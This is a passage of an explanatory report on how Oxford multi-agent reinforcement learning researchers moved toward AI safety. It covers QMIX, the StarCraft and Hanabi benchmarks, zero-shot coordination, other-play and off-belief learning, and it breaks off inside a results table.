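# How Oxford multi-agent learning researchers came to present their work as AI safety

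## Who were Oxford's multi-agent learning researchers, and what problem did they study?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. From about 2016, a fairly small group of researchers at the University of Oxford helped make MARL an active field. They wrote some of its best-known algorithms and helped build two of its standard tests, one based on the video game StarCraft II and the other on the card game Hanabi.

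Several of the same people now work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They study language-model agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools or exchanging messages), look for security flaws that arise when AI systems interact, and write about risks to society as a whole. Some of this research is new, and some may be older research described differently. The shift could be due to funders interested in safety, to Cooperative AI, a research programme set out in 2020, or to the arrival of capable language models. All three came within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

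### Learning alone and learning together

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For example, a chess program might play thousands of games and increasingly choose the moves that lead to wins. Its rule for choosing moves is called its policy.

If two self-driving cars are learning to share a junction, what the first car learned yesterday about the second may be false today, because the second has been learning too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call such an environment non-stationary from each agent's point of view, and connect this with the difficulty groups of learners have in settling on stable behaviour.

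Self-play is a common way to train agents. The agent practises with copies or past versions of itself, as the programs that surpassed human players at Go did. In team games, the term also covers agents that train together and are then tested with the same partners. Researchers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring, so that different laboratories can compare their methods. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, was such a benchmark for single agents.

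The agents' goals matter as much as how they practise. In a fully cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward, like a squad of StarCraft soldiers that wins or loses together. In a mixed-motive setting, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 points if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up losing 2 points each, though both would prefer to lose 1.

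Ordinary learning algorithms fell into this trap. When Foerster and colleagues had two of them play the game repeatedly, the pair averaged −1.98 a round. With the new learning rule (LOLA, after the paper's title), which has each agent account for how its actions change what the other learns, the average rose to −1.06.

Few researchers studied this at the time. Foerster and colleagues observed that most work in deep MARL, which uses neural networks, dealt with fully cooperative or purely competitive games, because progress is easier to measure there. They argued that learning agents would soon take part in human society, and that failing to make them capable of reciprocity would have "disastrous outcomes". This warning about social harm appeared in 2017, three years before the Cooperative AI programme. But it takes up only a sentence in the introduction of a technical paper, and the experiments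 are small two-player games.

### One reward, many private views

The model behind the Oxford work on teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process describes one agent acting step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" that each agent picks its own action. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, write the model as

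G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of agents, and S is the set of possible states of the world.
- U is the set of actions open to each agent. All n agents choose at the same moment, and their choices together form the joint action **u**.
- P(s′ | s, **u**) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the team takes joint action **u**.
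- r(s, **u**) is the reward. There is a single reward function for the whole team, so every agent receives the same number.
- Z is the set of possible observations, and O(s, a) is the observation that agent a receives in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. The team tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each agent a remembers its history τᵃ of past observations and actions. Its policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ) gives the probability of each action based only on that history. In this setup, a StarCraft soldier sees only a circle of ground around itself, so it cannot distinguish a teammate that has moved out of sight from one that has died.

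These private views make the problem hard. If every agent could see the full state, one could work out the best joint action for each state and give each agent its part, which is single-agent learning with a longer list of actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, estimates that otherwise each agent has about |A| to the power (|O| to the power H) possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and H the number of time steps. With two actions, two observations and five steps, one agent has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible policies, and a pair has about 18 quintillion combinations. In the worst case, the work needed to find the best team policy grows doubly exponentially.

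Researchers usually train the agents together and then have them act separately, an approach called "centralised training for decentralised execution". During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history. Once training ends, each agent has only its own history. QMIX, a 2018 algorithm by Tabish Rashid, Mikayel Samvelyan, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Jakob Foerster and others, takes this approach. It learns to estimate how good each action is for each agent, and combines these estimates into one for the team. It then corrects the team estimate against the shared reward, and uses that correction to adjust the individual agents' estimates. After training, each agent acts on its own estimates and no longer needs the team's. Amato traces the general idea of centralised training to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s.

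This research assumes that no agent can gain at its teammates' expense and that a single trainer controls every agent. Neither assumption holds for AI agents that rival companies build separately and release into the same markets and networks.

### The groups

Most of the early papers came from WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's reinforcement learning group in the computer science department. WhiRL lists seven postdocs and 21 doctoral students over the years, among them Foerster, Schroeder de Witt, Rashid and Gregory Farquhar. Whiteson's interests are reinforcement learning and imitation learning (learning by copying demonstrations), mainly for robots and video games.

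Philip Torr, a co-author of the StarCraft benchmark, leads a much older group in the engineering department. The Torr Vision Group began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005, moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, and worked on computer vision for most of its history. It now lists its subjects as AI safety and AI for science. The group says its methods were moving into real use, so their reliability began to matter. Its safety work includes deepfake detection, guardrails for language models and the security of language-model agents. MARL was a minor part of the group's research, and the group came to safety mostly through other work.

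FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, is also in the engineering department. Foerster founded it to study learning among many agents, including agents that must cooperate with people. The Oxford Witt Lab (OWL), Schroeder de Witt's group in the same department, works on multi-agent security, which covers threats that interactions between AI agents create or worsen, and defences against those threats.

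In computer science, a separate circle of researchers studies games and verification. Verification means proving that a system has a stated property, whereas a MARL researcher would train the system and watch what it does. Lewis Hammond studied in this circle; in a speaker's biography for the Foresight Institute, he names Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez as his supervisors. He works on questions such as which outcomes a group of self-interested agents can reach, and how to design rules that steer them to a good one. He gave safety as his motive while he was a student. In *Lewis Hammond*, a profile written for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, he says that AI systems broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk.

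### Who worked where, 2016–2026

- 2016: Foerster and Yannis Assael, both doctoral students in WhiRL, publish papers on agents that learn to communicate. Whiteson is one of their co-authors, having arrived from Amsterdam the year before, according to WhiRL.
- 2017: Foerster does his work on LOLA at OpenAI. The University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page also records internships at Google Brain and DeepMind during his doctorate.
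- 2019: By the time the StarCraft benchmark appears, Foerster is at Facebook AI Research in California. In December the self-driving car company Waymo announces that it is buying Latent Logic, which Whiteson co-founded, and that he will join Waymo with the team, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Acquires U.K.-Based AI Firm That Simulates Human Behavior* (2019) reported. He keeps his Oxford post.
- 2021: Foerster joins Oxford's engineering department in the autumn and sets up FLAIR. Schroeder de Witt becomes its first postdoc, on a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on Cooperative AI.
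- 2023: Foerster wins 2.3 million euros from the European Research Council for work on coordination between people and AI. In December Hammond (2023), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tells an audience that he is finishing his doctorate while serving as CAIF's research director.
- 2025: Whiteson still holds both jobs in December, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025).
- 2026: Foerster divides his time equally between Oxford and Meta, Facebook's parent company. In June the government announces funding for the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with Foerster as director. It joins FLAIR and WhiRL with three groups from London universities.

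### Several groups under one name

"Oxford" refers to at least five groups in two departments, and their aims differ. That complicates any claim that Oxford's MARL researchers turned to safety. Oxford could produce more safety papers in 2026 than in 2018 because students such as Hammond arrived already interested in safety, or because Torr's group, which has 25 to 30 people at any one time according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page, took up guardrails. Departures also raise the share of safety work among those who remain. Tim Rocktäschel, for example, was a postdoc in WhiRL and now leads a team at Google DeepMind and a lab at University College London. Both the number and the share of safety papers can therefore rise considerably without any MARL researcher changing the question they work on.

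The researchers at the centre of the early work later took different directions, and Whiteson shows little sign of having turned to AI safety. An early University of Oxford headline connected to him, *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles*, uses "safe" to mean causing fewer road accidents. BOLD, which now includes his group and Foerster's, has three research themes: alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks, learning with people, and robots. Safety is not one of them, although the University of Oxford promises systems that operate safely.

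Foerster's relation to AI safety is harder to determine. The publication list on his own site runs from his early papers to 2022, and no title on it contains the word "safe" or "safety". He deliberately leaves the list out of date, so it is evidence only about the earlier years. The site also carries open letters against armed drones, a sign of concern about AI's effects on the world that did not obviously come from the AI safety field. His engineering department page describes his work on zero-shot coordination (getting an agent to work well at once with a partner trained separately) as a crucial step towards human-AI coordination, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster* profile, which dates from 2023 or later, describes it as a crucial step towards *safe* human-AI coordination. The added word may only reflect the profile's audience, which is interested in governance.

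Schroeder de Witt is the clearest case of a researcher who moved from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) to security. He trained in WhiRL and helped write both QMIX and the StarCraft benchmark. His University of Oxford page now lists his MARL papers under "prior work", though his security lab still uses MARL among its methods.

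## What did the StarCraft and Hanabi benchmarks measure, and why were they built?

Researchers who proposed a new method for teams of learning agents used to test it on a small problem they had designed themselves. Samvelyan and colleagues objected that such problems could be too simple, or tuned to suit the method, which made progress hard to measure. Two benchmarks from 2019 gave the field common tests. The StarCraft benchmark came mostly from Oxford, and the Hanabi benchmark came from Google's laboratories, with a single Oxford author.

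### Fourteen battles

In a full game of StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and fights. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) includes only the fighting. In each of its 14 scenarios, learning agents control one army, with one agent per unit, and the game's built-in script controls the opposing army.

A unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, so it has to approach an enemy before firing. At each step, the agent controlling it can make it move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within range. StarCraft units normally fire back without orders, but the designers turned this off for the agents' units, so the agents have to learn to return fire.

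During training, the team earns points for damage, 10 more for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, scaled so that a whole battle is worth about 20. The published score is instead the test win rate. After every 10,000 steps of training, the team stops experimenting and fights 32 test battles, and the test win rate is the share it wins. Running out of time counts as a defeat. One battle in 32 is about three percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little, and Samvelyan and colleagues recommend reporting the median of several training runs.

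In the scenario called "corridor", six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. Both fight at close quarters, so on open ground the Zerglings can surround the Zealots. The Zealots can win by standing together across a narrow passage, where only a few Zerglings can reach them at once. This is hard to discover by trial and error, because hitting the nearest Zergling earns points immediately, while walking to the passage earns nothing until the other Zealots come too. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that the need for this kind of exploration held agents back in many of the hardest scenarios. The best algorithm they tried won 1% of its corridor battles, and the others won none.

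That algorithm was QMIX. Samvelyan and colleagues compared it with three others:

- VDN also merges the agents' estimates into one for the team, but simply by adding them up.
- Independent Q-learning (IQL) has each agent learn alone, as if its teammates were part of the landscape.
- COMA, an earlier Oxford method, tries to work out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result.

They also ran a fixed script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy. Averaging their win rates within each group of scenarios gives these figures, in per cent:

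| Group | Scenarios | QMIX | VDN | IQL | COMA | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 98 | 94 | 48 | 36 | 45 |
| Hard | 4 | 75 | 69 | 50 | 16 | 11 |
| Super hard | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win rates fall from row to row partly because Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how well the algorithms had done. QMIX's 25% in the last row comes almost entirely from two of the five scenarios. It won 69% of battles in one where a mixed squad with a medical unit faces a slightly larger one, and 49% in another where 27 marines face 30. In the other three it won 3% or less. QMIX was not always the best algorithm. In a hard scenario with 24 units on each side, it won 85% of battles, while IQL won 99%.

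All six researchers who wrote QMIX also co-wrote SMAC, so the group whose method scored highest had also designed the test. But they published the code for both, so other laboratories could check the ranking. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht of the University of Edinburgh did something close to this in *SMAClite* (2023). They rebuilt the benchmark without the StarCraft software and found that the algorithms kept their relative ranking.

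### Why StarCraft, and why a shared reward?

Samvelyan and colleagues gave practical reasons for studying teams of learning agents. Self-driving cars, drones and other robots increasingly have to coordinate, and so do the parts of systems that route network traffic, distribute energy or move goods. Sensors are noisy and communication is limited, so each agent has to act on its own observations. The researchers also wanted to repeat the success of the Atari benchmark, which had helped research on single agents move beyond toy problems.

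They chose a fully cooperative setting partly for convenience. In a mixed-motive setting, an agent's score depends on which opponents the researcher picks, but a team with one goal can be scored by whether it wins. They added that many real systems have one operator who can set a single goal, such as reducing traffic. The LOLA paper, which Foerster and Whiteson also co-wrote, had made a similar point two years earlier.

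The SMAC paper contains no safety argument. It mentions cars and drones as machines that need to coordinate, but does not discuss what might happen if they coordinate badly. For future work, it proposes harder scenarios, more varied units and better exploration. This is good evidence of how its ten authors presented the work in 2019, but weak evidence of what they privately cared about. Eight of them gave Oxford as their affiliation. The other two were Foerster, by then at Facebook, and Samvelyan, at the Russian-Armenian University.

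### A card game with hidden hands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order. Each card on a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names one colour or number and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens and recovers one by discarding a card or completing a stack. Playing a wrong card loses the team one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019), a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it needs.

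Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose no red card is on the table yet, and a teammate tells you only that one of your cards is red. Your teammate had little reason to spend a token on that hint unless you could play the card now, so it is probably a red 1. Bard and colleagues call this reasoning about what others believe and intend "theory of mind". They considered it the main reason to study the game, along with the hope that AI systems would one day work well with people.

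The first of their two challenges was self-play. Their agent, ACHA, averaged 22.73 points with two players after 20 billion training steps. BAD, a method by Foerster and others that tracks what every player could know, reached 23.92. With five players, ACHA averaged 16.80, while a hand-written program scored 24.89 by using its hints as a code.

The second challenge was playing with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues took ten ACHA agents that had trained separately, added one agent of another type, and had each play 1,000 two-player games with each of the others. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves. Their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some averaged close to zero with every other agent. The ACHA agents had all learned by the same method but had settled on different private codes. For example, one used a colour hint to mean that its teammate's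 fourth card was safe to discard, while another used colour hints to show which card to play.

The near-zero averages exaggerate the failure somewhat. A team that plays 15 cards correctly and then loses its last life scores zero under the official rules, though many earlier studies would have given it 15. Bard and colleagues noted that the scoring rule matters much more with unfamiliar partners, who misread one another more often. They also recommended letting an agent watch ten of its new partners' games beforehand, but their own agents could not use such examples. Their experiment therefore shows that the agents' codes were incompatible, but not how well an agent designed to adapt would have done.

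The Hanabi paper had 15 authors. Eight worked at DeepMind and five at Google Brain, another Google laboratory. Another, affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University, did his part at Google Brain. Foerster, the only one affiliated with Oxford, did his at DeepMind. Hanabi is relevant to Oxford's history mainly because he and his students kept using it.

This paper has no safety argument either. It comes closest with the example of a driver who sees other cars stop and infers that a hidden pedestrian is crossing, but it uses the example to explain theory of mind. Six years later, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Ravi Hammond (not Lewis) and colleagues, 2025) cited Bard and colleagues' Hanabi Challenge for the claim that rigid conventions can pose safety risks when people are unable to adapt to them. The 2019 paper reports that the learned conventions were brittle, but it does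 not conclude that they pose a safety risk.

### Winning without looking

By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), a group that included Foerster, Whiteson and Samvelyan, tested whether those wins required the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. They trained agents whose only inputs were which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed. These agents couldn't see enemies or teammates, so they could do little more than replay a memorised list of orders.

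These blind agents did as well as agents with normal sight in four scenarios, including one with 24 units on each side. In several others they won often, though less often than agents that could see. They failed to learn a good policy in only four, including corridor.

Memorising worked because the same units started each scenario in the same places, so if little else varied, orders that had won before would probably win again. Ellis and colleagues also tried to use the time step alone to predict trained QMIX teams' estimates of how well a battle was going. For most of a battle, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate.

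These results mean that a high win rate in the 2019 table does not prove that QMIX's agents used what they saw, although they may well have. QMIX had made real progress in two of the five super-hard scenarios, and blind agents later did well in both, though sighted agents were still clearly better in the battle of 27 marines against 30. Every algorithm had failed in the other three scenarios in 2019, and the blind agents failed in them too.

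Ellis and colleagues found a related weakness in SMAC. Each agent had its own limited view, which was meant to make the problem hard. But units can see further than they can shoot, and the armies start close together, so an agent can already see most of what it needs and rarely depends on something only a teammate can see. The task was still formally a Dec-POMDP, but it lacked much of the intended difficulty.

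Their replacement, SMACv2, draws each team's units at random before every battle and varies the starting positions. The armies start either mirrored across the map or with the enemy surrounding the learners. Units also have their sight and attack ranges from the game instead of all sharing the same ones. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. QMIX and its main rival, MAPPO, won roughly half their battles when the teams were equal in size, but very few when they had 20 units against 23.

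An optional version makes private information matter more. Only the first unit to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards, and in the recommended setting its teammates never see that enemy. Agents nearly solved some of these battles when every unit could see all enemies in range, but struggled when only the first unit to spot an enemy could see it.

Ellis and colleagues argued for a new benchmark because the old one no longer separated good methods from better ones, and because agents need to cope with unfamiliar situations to be usable in the real world. They also advised researchers to test on several benchmarks, since a whole field can overfit to one.

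### How researchers use them now

Both StarCraft benchmarks are still in regular use. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SMAC a standard testbed and uses both versions to test whether teams withstand disruption. *MASTARS* (2026) uses SMACv2 to study learning from recorded games. It produced the recordings with QMIX, run on the software that Samvelyan and colleagues released with SMAC.

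Researchers have also applied language models to the benchmark. *DLM* (2026) trains one to make decisions across many StarCraft battles. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), each unit runs its own copy of an automatically written program instead of a trained neural network. One of these programs is for a super-hard scenario in which QMIX had won 2% of its battles. This is still research on StarCraft, and using a language model does not by itself make it safety research.

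Researchers still criticize the original SMAC. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) warns that researchers rely too heavily on SMAC and one football game, and reports that leading methods can fall behind standard ones on a wider set of tasks. *MARPO* (2025) argues that the scripted enemies vary so little that agents overfit to them. It therefore adds tests on SMAC-Hard, a variant in which the enemy switches between several scripts.

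Hanabi's use has changed further. Self-play is close to solved, and Dizdarević and colleagues, most of whom belong to Foerster's group, report a two-player average of 24.61 points. They turned the game into a test of how well agents play with people. They trained agents to imitate human players, using about 148,000 games from a public website, then improved them through further practice while keeping their play close to human style. Other researchers can have their own agents play 1,000 games with these human-like agents but cannot download them, which makes it harder to tune an agent to them.

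Researchers also use Hanabi to test language models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, and the best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Their scores can't be compared with those of Bard and colleagues, because teams in the 2026 study kept their points when they ran out of lives. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) separately scores how well a model infers the reasons behind its partners' hints.

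In November 2026, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues in Foerster's group argued in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that full Hanabi is too complicated to show why language-model agents fail to coordinate. They used much smaller games instead, including a cut-down Hanabi. Most failures in these games occurred because agents assumed a convention that their partner did not share. For instance, one player might take every hinted card to be playable when the player giving the hint did not mean that. Bard and colleagues had found much the same problem in 2019 in an entirely different kind of agent.

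### From the game to the world

A high SMAC score showed that a learning method could train a team to beat a particular scripted opponent in battles it had practised many times. This was an achievement, because the obvious tactic of attacking the nearest enemy together usually lost. But the score was weak evidence of how the team would do in new battles, as the blind agents showed, and it didn't measure how well agents would work with partners from another laboratory, because one process had trained the whole team. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes even SMACv2, despite its variety, as "still game-like, not physical".

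Most harms that concern safety researchers would not have affected the score. The maps had no bystanders to protect and no operator who might want to halt the battle. Because the agents on a team shared a reward, even winning every battle would not show how they would behave when their interests conflicted.

Hanabi came closer than StarCraft to testing whether an agent can work with someone it has not practised with, which also matters outside games. Hanabi scores are also incomplete, because they don't measure which partners people prefer. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people preferred partners that followed hand-written rules to partners trained by reinforcement learning, although both scored about the same.

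There is some evidence that skill at Hanabi carries over to other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings of Hanabi moves, then tested it on a different cooperative game, in which ten players must make their guesses add up to a hidden number without seeing one another's guesses. Its success rate rose from about 61% to 72%, which is a useful gain but only shows improvement on another game.

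Hayler and colleagues call success on their small games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. In one game, two agents meet in a narrow tunnel and one must give way. The researchers note that Waymo's self-driving cars have had trouble with ties like this, and expect a language model that writes bad tunnel policies to write bad driving policies too. That is plausible, but "necessary" may be too strong, because roads have priority rules and markings that settle many such ties, and the tunnel game deliberately leaves them out.

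## How did work on unfamiliar partners become an argument about safety?

Self-play produces agents that work well with the partners they trained with and often badly with anyone else. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* with an example of robots that have to avoid colliding. Each robot can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. A pair that trains together settles on one side at random and stops colliding. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time. Slowing down would work better with a stranger, but two robots that agree on a side have no reason to learn to do it.

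This problem arises in cooperative games, which can have several equally good solutions that fail when mixed. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in calling such a solution a convention, a regularity that settles a coordination problem and then sustains itself. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right, but once most people drive on the left, everyone else has reason to do the same. Mixing solutions causes no trouble in chess, Go or two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and all optimal ways of playing are interchangeable.

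Four researchers at Facebook AI Research, including Foerster, turned this weakness into a research problem, which they called zero-shot coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which several designers build agents separately, knowing that the agents will have to work together in tasks nobody can list in advance. The designers may agree on a learning method, but not on what their agents should do. For example, cars from different manufacturers have to deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic every day. The question is which learning method the manufacturers should agree on. Foerster brought this question with him when he joined Oxford in 2021.

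### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game. You and a stranger each pull one of ten levers, without talking. If you both pull the same lever, you receive its payoff, and otherwise you get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. You have no shared names for the levers, so you cannot both decide to pull "the first one".

Two agents score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and a tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together learn to pull the same 1-point lever and score every time, but each pair settles on one of the nine by chance. An agent from one pair therefore matches an agent from another with probability 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11 points. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would earn about eight times as much. Agents that have never trained together can both find that lever because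 it is the only one with its value. Self-play never settles on it because agents that train together can earn more by coordinating on a 1-point lever.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, builds this reasoning into training. It looks for the team policy π with the highest value of

OP(π) = (1 / |Φ|) × Σ J(π¹, φ(π²))

where the sum has one term for each φ in Φ. The symbols have these meanings:

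- π¹ and π² are the policies of the two players, and together they make up π.
- J is the total reward the team can expect when two policies play together. Self-play simply maximises J(π¹, π²).
- φ is a symmetry of the game, which is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling.
- Φ is the set of all the symmetries and |Φ| is their number, so dividing by |Φ| turns the sum into an average.

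In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. The 0.9 lever can't trade places with the others because its payoff is different. If the policy is for both players to pull the same 1-point lever, reshuffling makes the second player equally likely to pull any of the nine. The players then match one time in nine, so the policy is worth 1/9 on average. If the policy is for both to pull the 0.9 lever, reshuffling changes nothing and the policy is still worth 0.9. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever.

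This works only if the partner uses the same method. An other-play agent and a self-play agent never pull the same lever, so together they score zero. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent designed to coordinate with a population of self-play agents would pick at random among the nine 1-point levers. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner's designer was also trying to build an agent that coordinates with unfamiliar partners.

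### Shuffling the colours

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the symmetry between the five colours. Swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game the same, but swapping the 1s and the 5s would change it, because players have to build each stack from 1 upwards. During training, each agent saw the colours in its own random order, so one agent's red might be its partner's blue. A code such as "red means discard your first card" cannot develop, since the partner sees a different colour from one game to the next.

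The researchers trained 12 agents by each method and paired them with one another. Agents trained with SAD, the self-play method the researchers started from, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with the other agents. Adding other-play raised the score with other agents to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. The researchers also tried an extra training exercise in which agents predict whether a card is ready to play or safe to discard. Adding only this exercise to SAD raised the score with other agents to 17.65, more than other-play did. Using both raised it to 22.07, with 24.06 in self-play, so other-play accounts for only part of the improvement.

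Other-play did not remove every private code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Shuffling the colours cannot prevent this, because the message is the same for every colour.

Treutlein and colleagues, who included Foerster, found a deeper flaw. Several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, and two agents may then break the tie differently. They suggested that this might explain the gap between 23.93 and 15.32 points. They also proved that a shared rule for breaking ties solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had defined it in 2020. But an arbitrary shared rule is a prior agreement, which strangers lack, so Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the 2020 definition did not serve its purpose. In their revision, designers may share only broad ideas for a learning method, not code, parameters or random seeds.

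In nearly all experiments of this kind, researchers run one program several times from different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as strangers, rather than asking independent teams to write their own versions of a method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this shortcut makes coordination look easier than it is. They tested other-play on Yokai, a newer cooperative game, varying details of the code such as the number of network layers and the starting weights, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a negligible difference. The shortcut therefore seems fair for teams that have all agreed on other-play, at least in this game. The experiment did not include partners that use another method.

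Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with unfamiliar human partners. They asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They gave each shuffled deck to two people, one playing with each agent, to even out luck with the cards. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 9 of the 20 games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 17 of the 20. These averages include the points people had when they ran out of lives. The trial was small, but the difference was large. The other-play agent's score is less impressive, because a hand-written program in a 2017 study had already averaged about 15 points with people.

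### Taking past moves literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the literal content of a Hanabi hint grounded information. Agents can add conventions to that literal meaning, and then build further conventions on those. For instance, once two agents agree that a hinted card is safe to play, not playing it can come to signal that something else is more urgent. A stranger who guesses the first convention wrongly is unlikely to understand the second.

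Off-belief learning trains an agent to ignore such meanings at first. It separates how the agent explains the past from how it plans the future. The method starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that chooses moves at random, and trains a new policy π₁ as follows:

1. The agent works out what the hidden cards might be, assuming that its partner chose every past move by π₀, which means at random.
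2. For each move it could make now, it estimates the reward that would follow if all the players used π₁ from then on. Those players will also treat earlier moves as random.
3. It favours the move with the highest estimate. Training repeats these steps until π₁ settles down.

In symbols, the value of a position to player i is

V(τⁱ) = Σ P(τ | τⁱ, π₀) × V₁(τ)

Here τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, and τ is a complete history of the game, including what was hidden from that player. P(τ | τⁱ, π₀) is the probability of τ given τⁱ if everyone had played π₀ so far. V₁(τ) is the expected reward from that point on if everyone plays π₁. The sum is over every complete history consistent with τⁱ.

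A private code works only if the receiver reads more into a move than its literal content. An off-belief agent treats its partner's move as random, and a random player's choices do not depend on the cards it can see, so the agent learns nothing from its partner's choice of move. Codes therefore have no effect on it, and agents do not learn to send them. They do learn to give useful hints, because a partner will act on what a hint literally reveals.

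Hu and colleagues tested this on a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. He can also decline to guess, which earns them 0.5 points. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game at once, which earns them 1 point.

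Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their own partners. But some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so when separately trained agents are paired, they win 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest, for an average of roughly zero. A Bob trained with off-belief learning treats the light as random. Guessing would earn him (10 − 10) / 2 = 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, and agents from separate training runs do the same.

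Alice's choice depends on expecting Bob to act sensibly from now on. In an older approach, cognitive hierarchies, the first-level agent treats its partner's future actions as random too. That agent ends the game for 1 point, because a random Bob might guess wrong even with the animal in front of him.

Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ once the designer fixes how much randomness to allow in choosing moves. Separate teams should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors. The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, off-belief learning is the same as self-play, so it would not by itself solve the lever game.

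Literal play wastes information, and people seem to expect more from a partner. *The Convention Gap* describes a 2019 study in which 41% of participants took a partner for human when its hints carried implied meanings, compared with 24% for a partner that chose hints only to reduce uncertainty. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat their procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. A level-2 agent that sees its partner avoid a seemingly good move infers that the partner probably knows of a reason against it. Each level adds one step of reasoning, the same one for every team.

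These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column pairs each agent with a program that imitates people's recorded games:

| Method | Self-play | Separately trained partners | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
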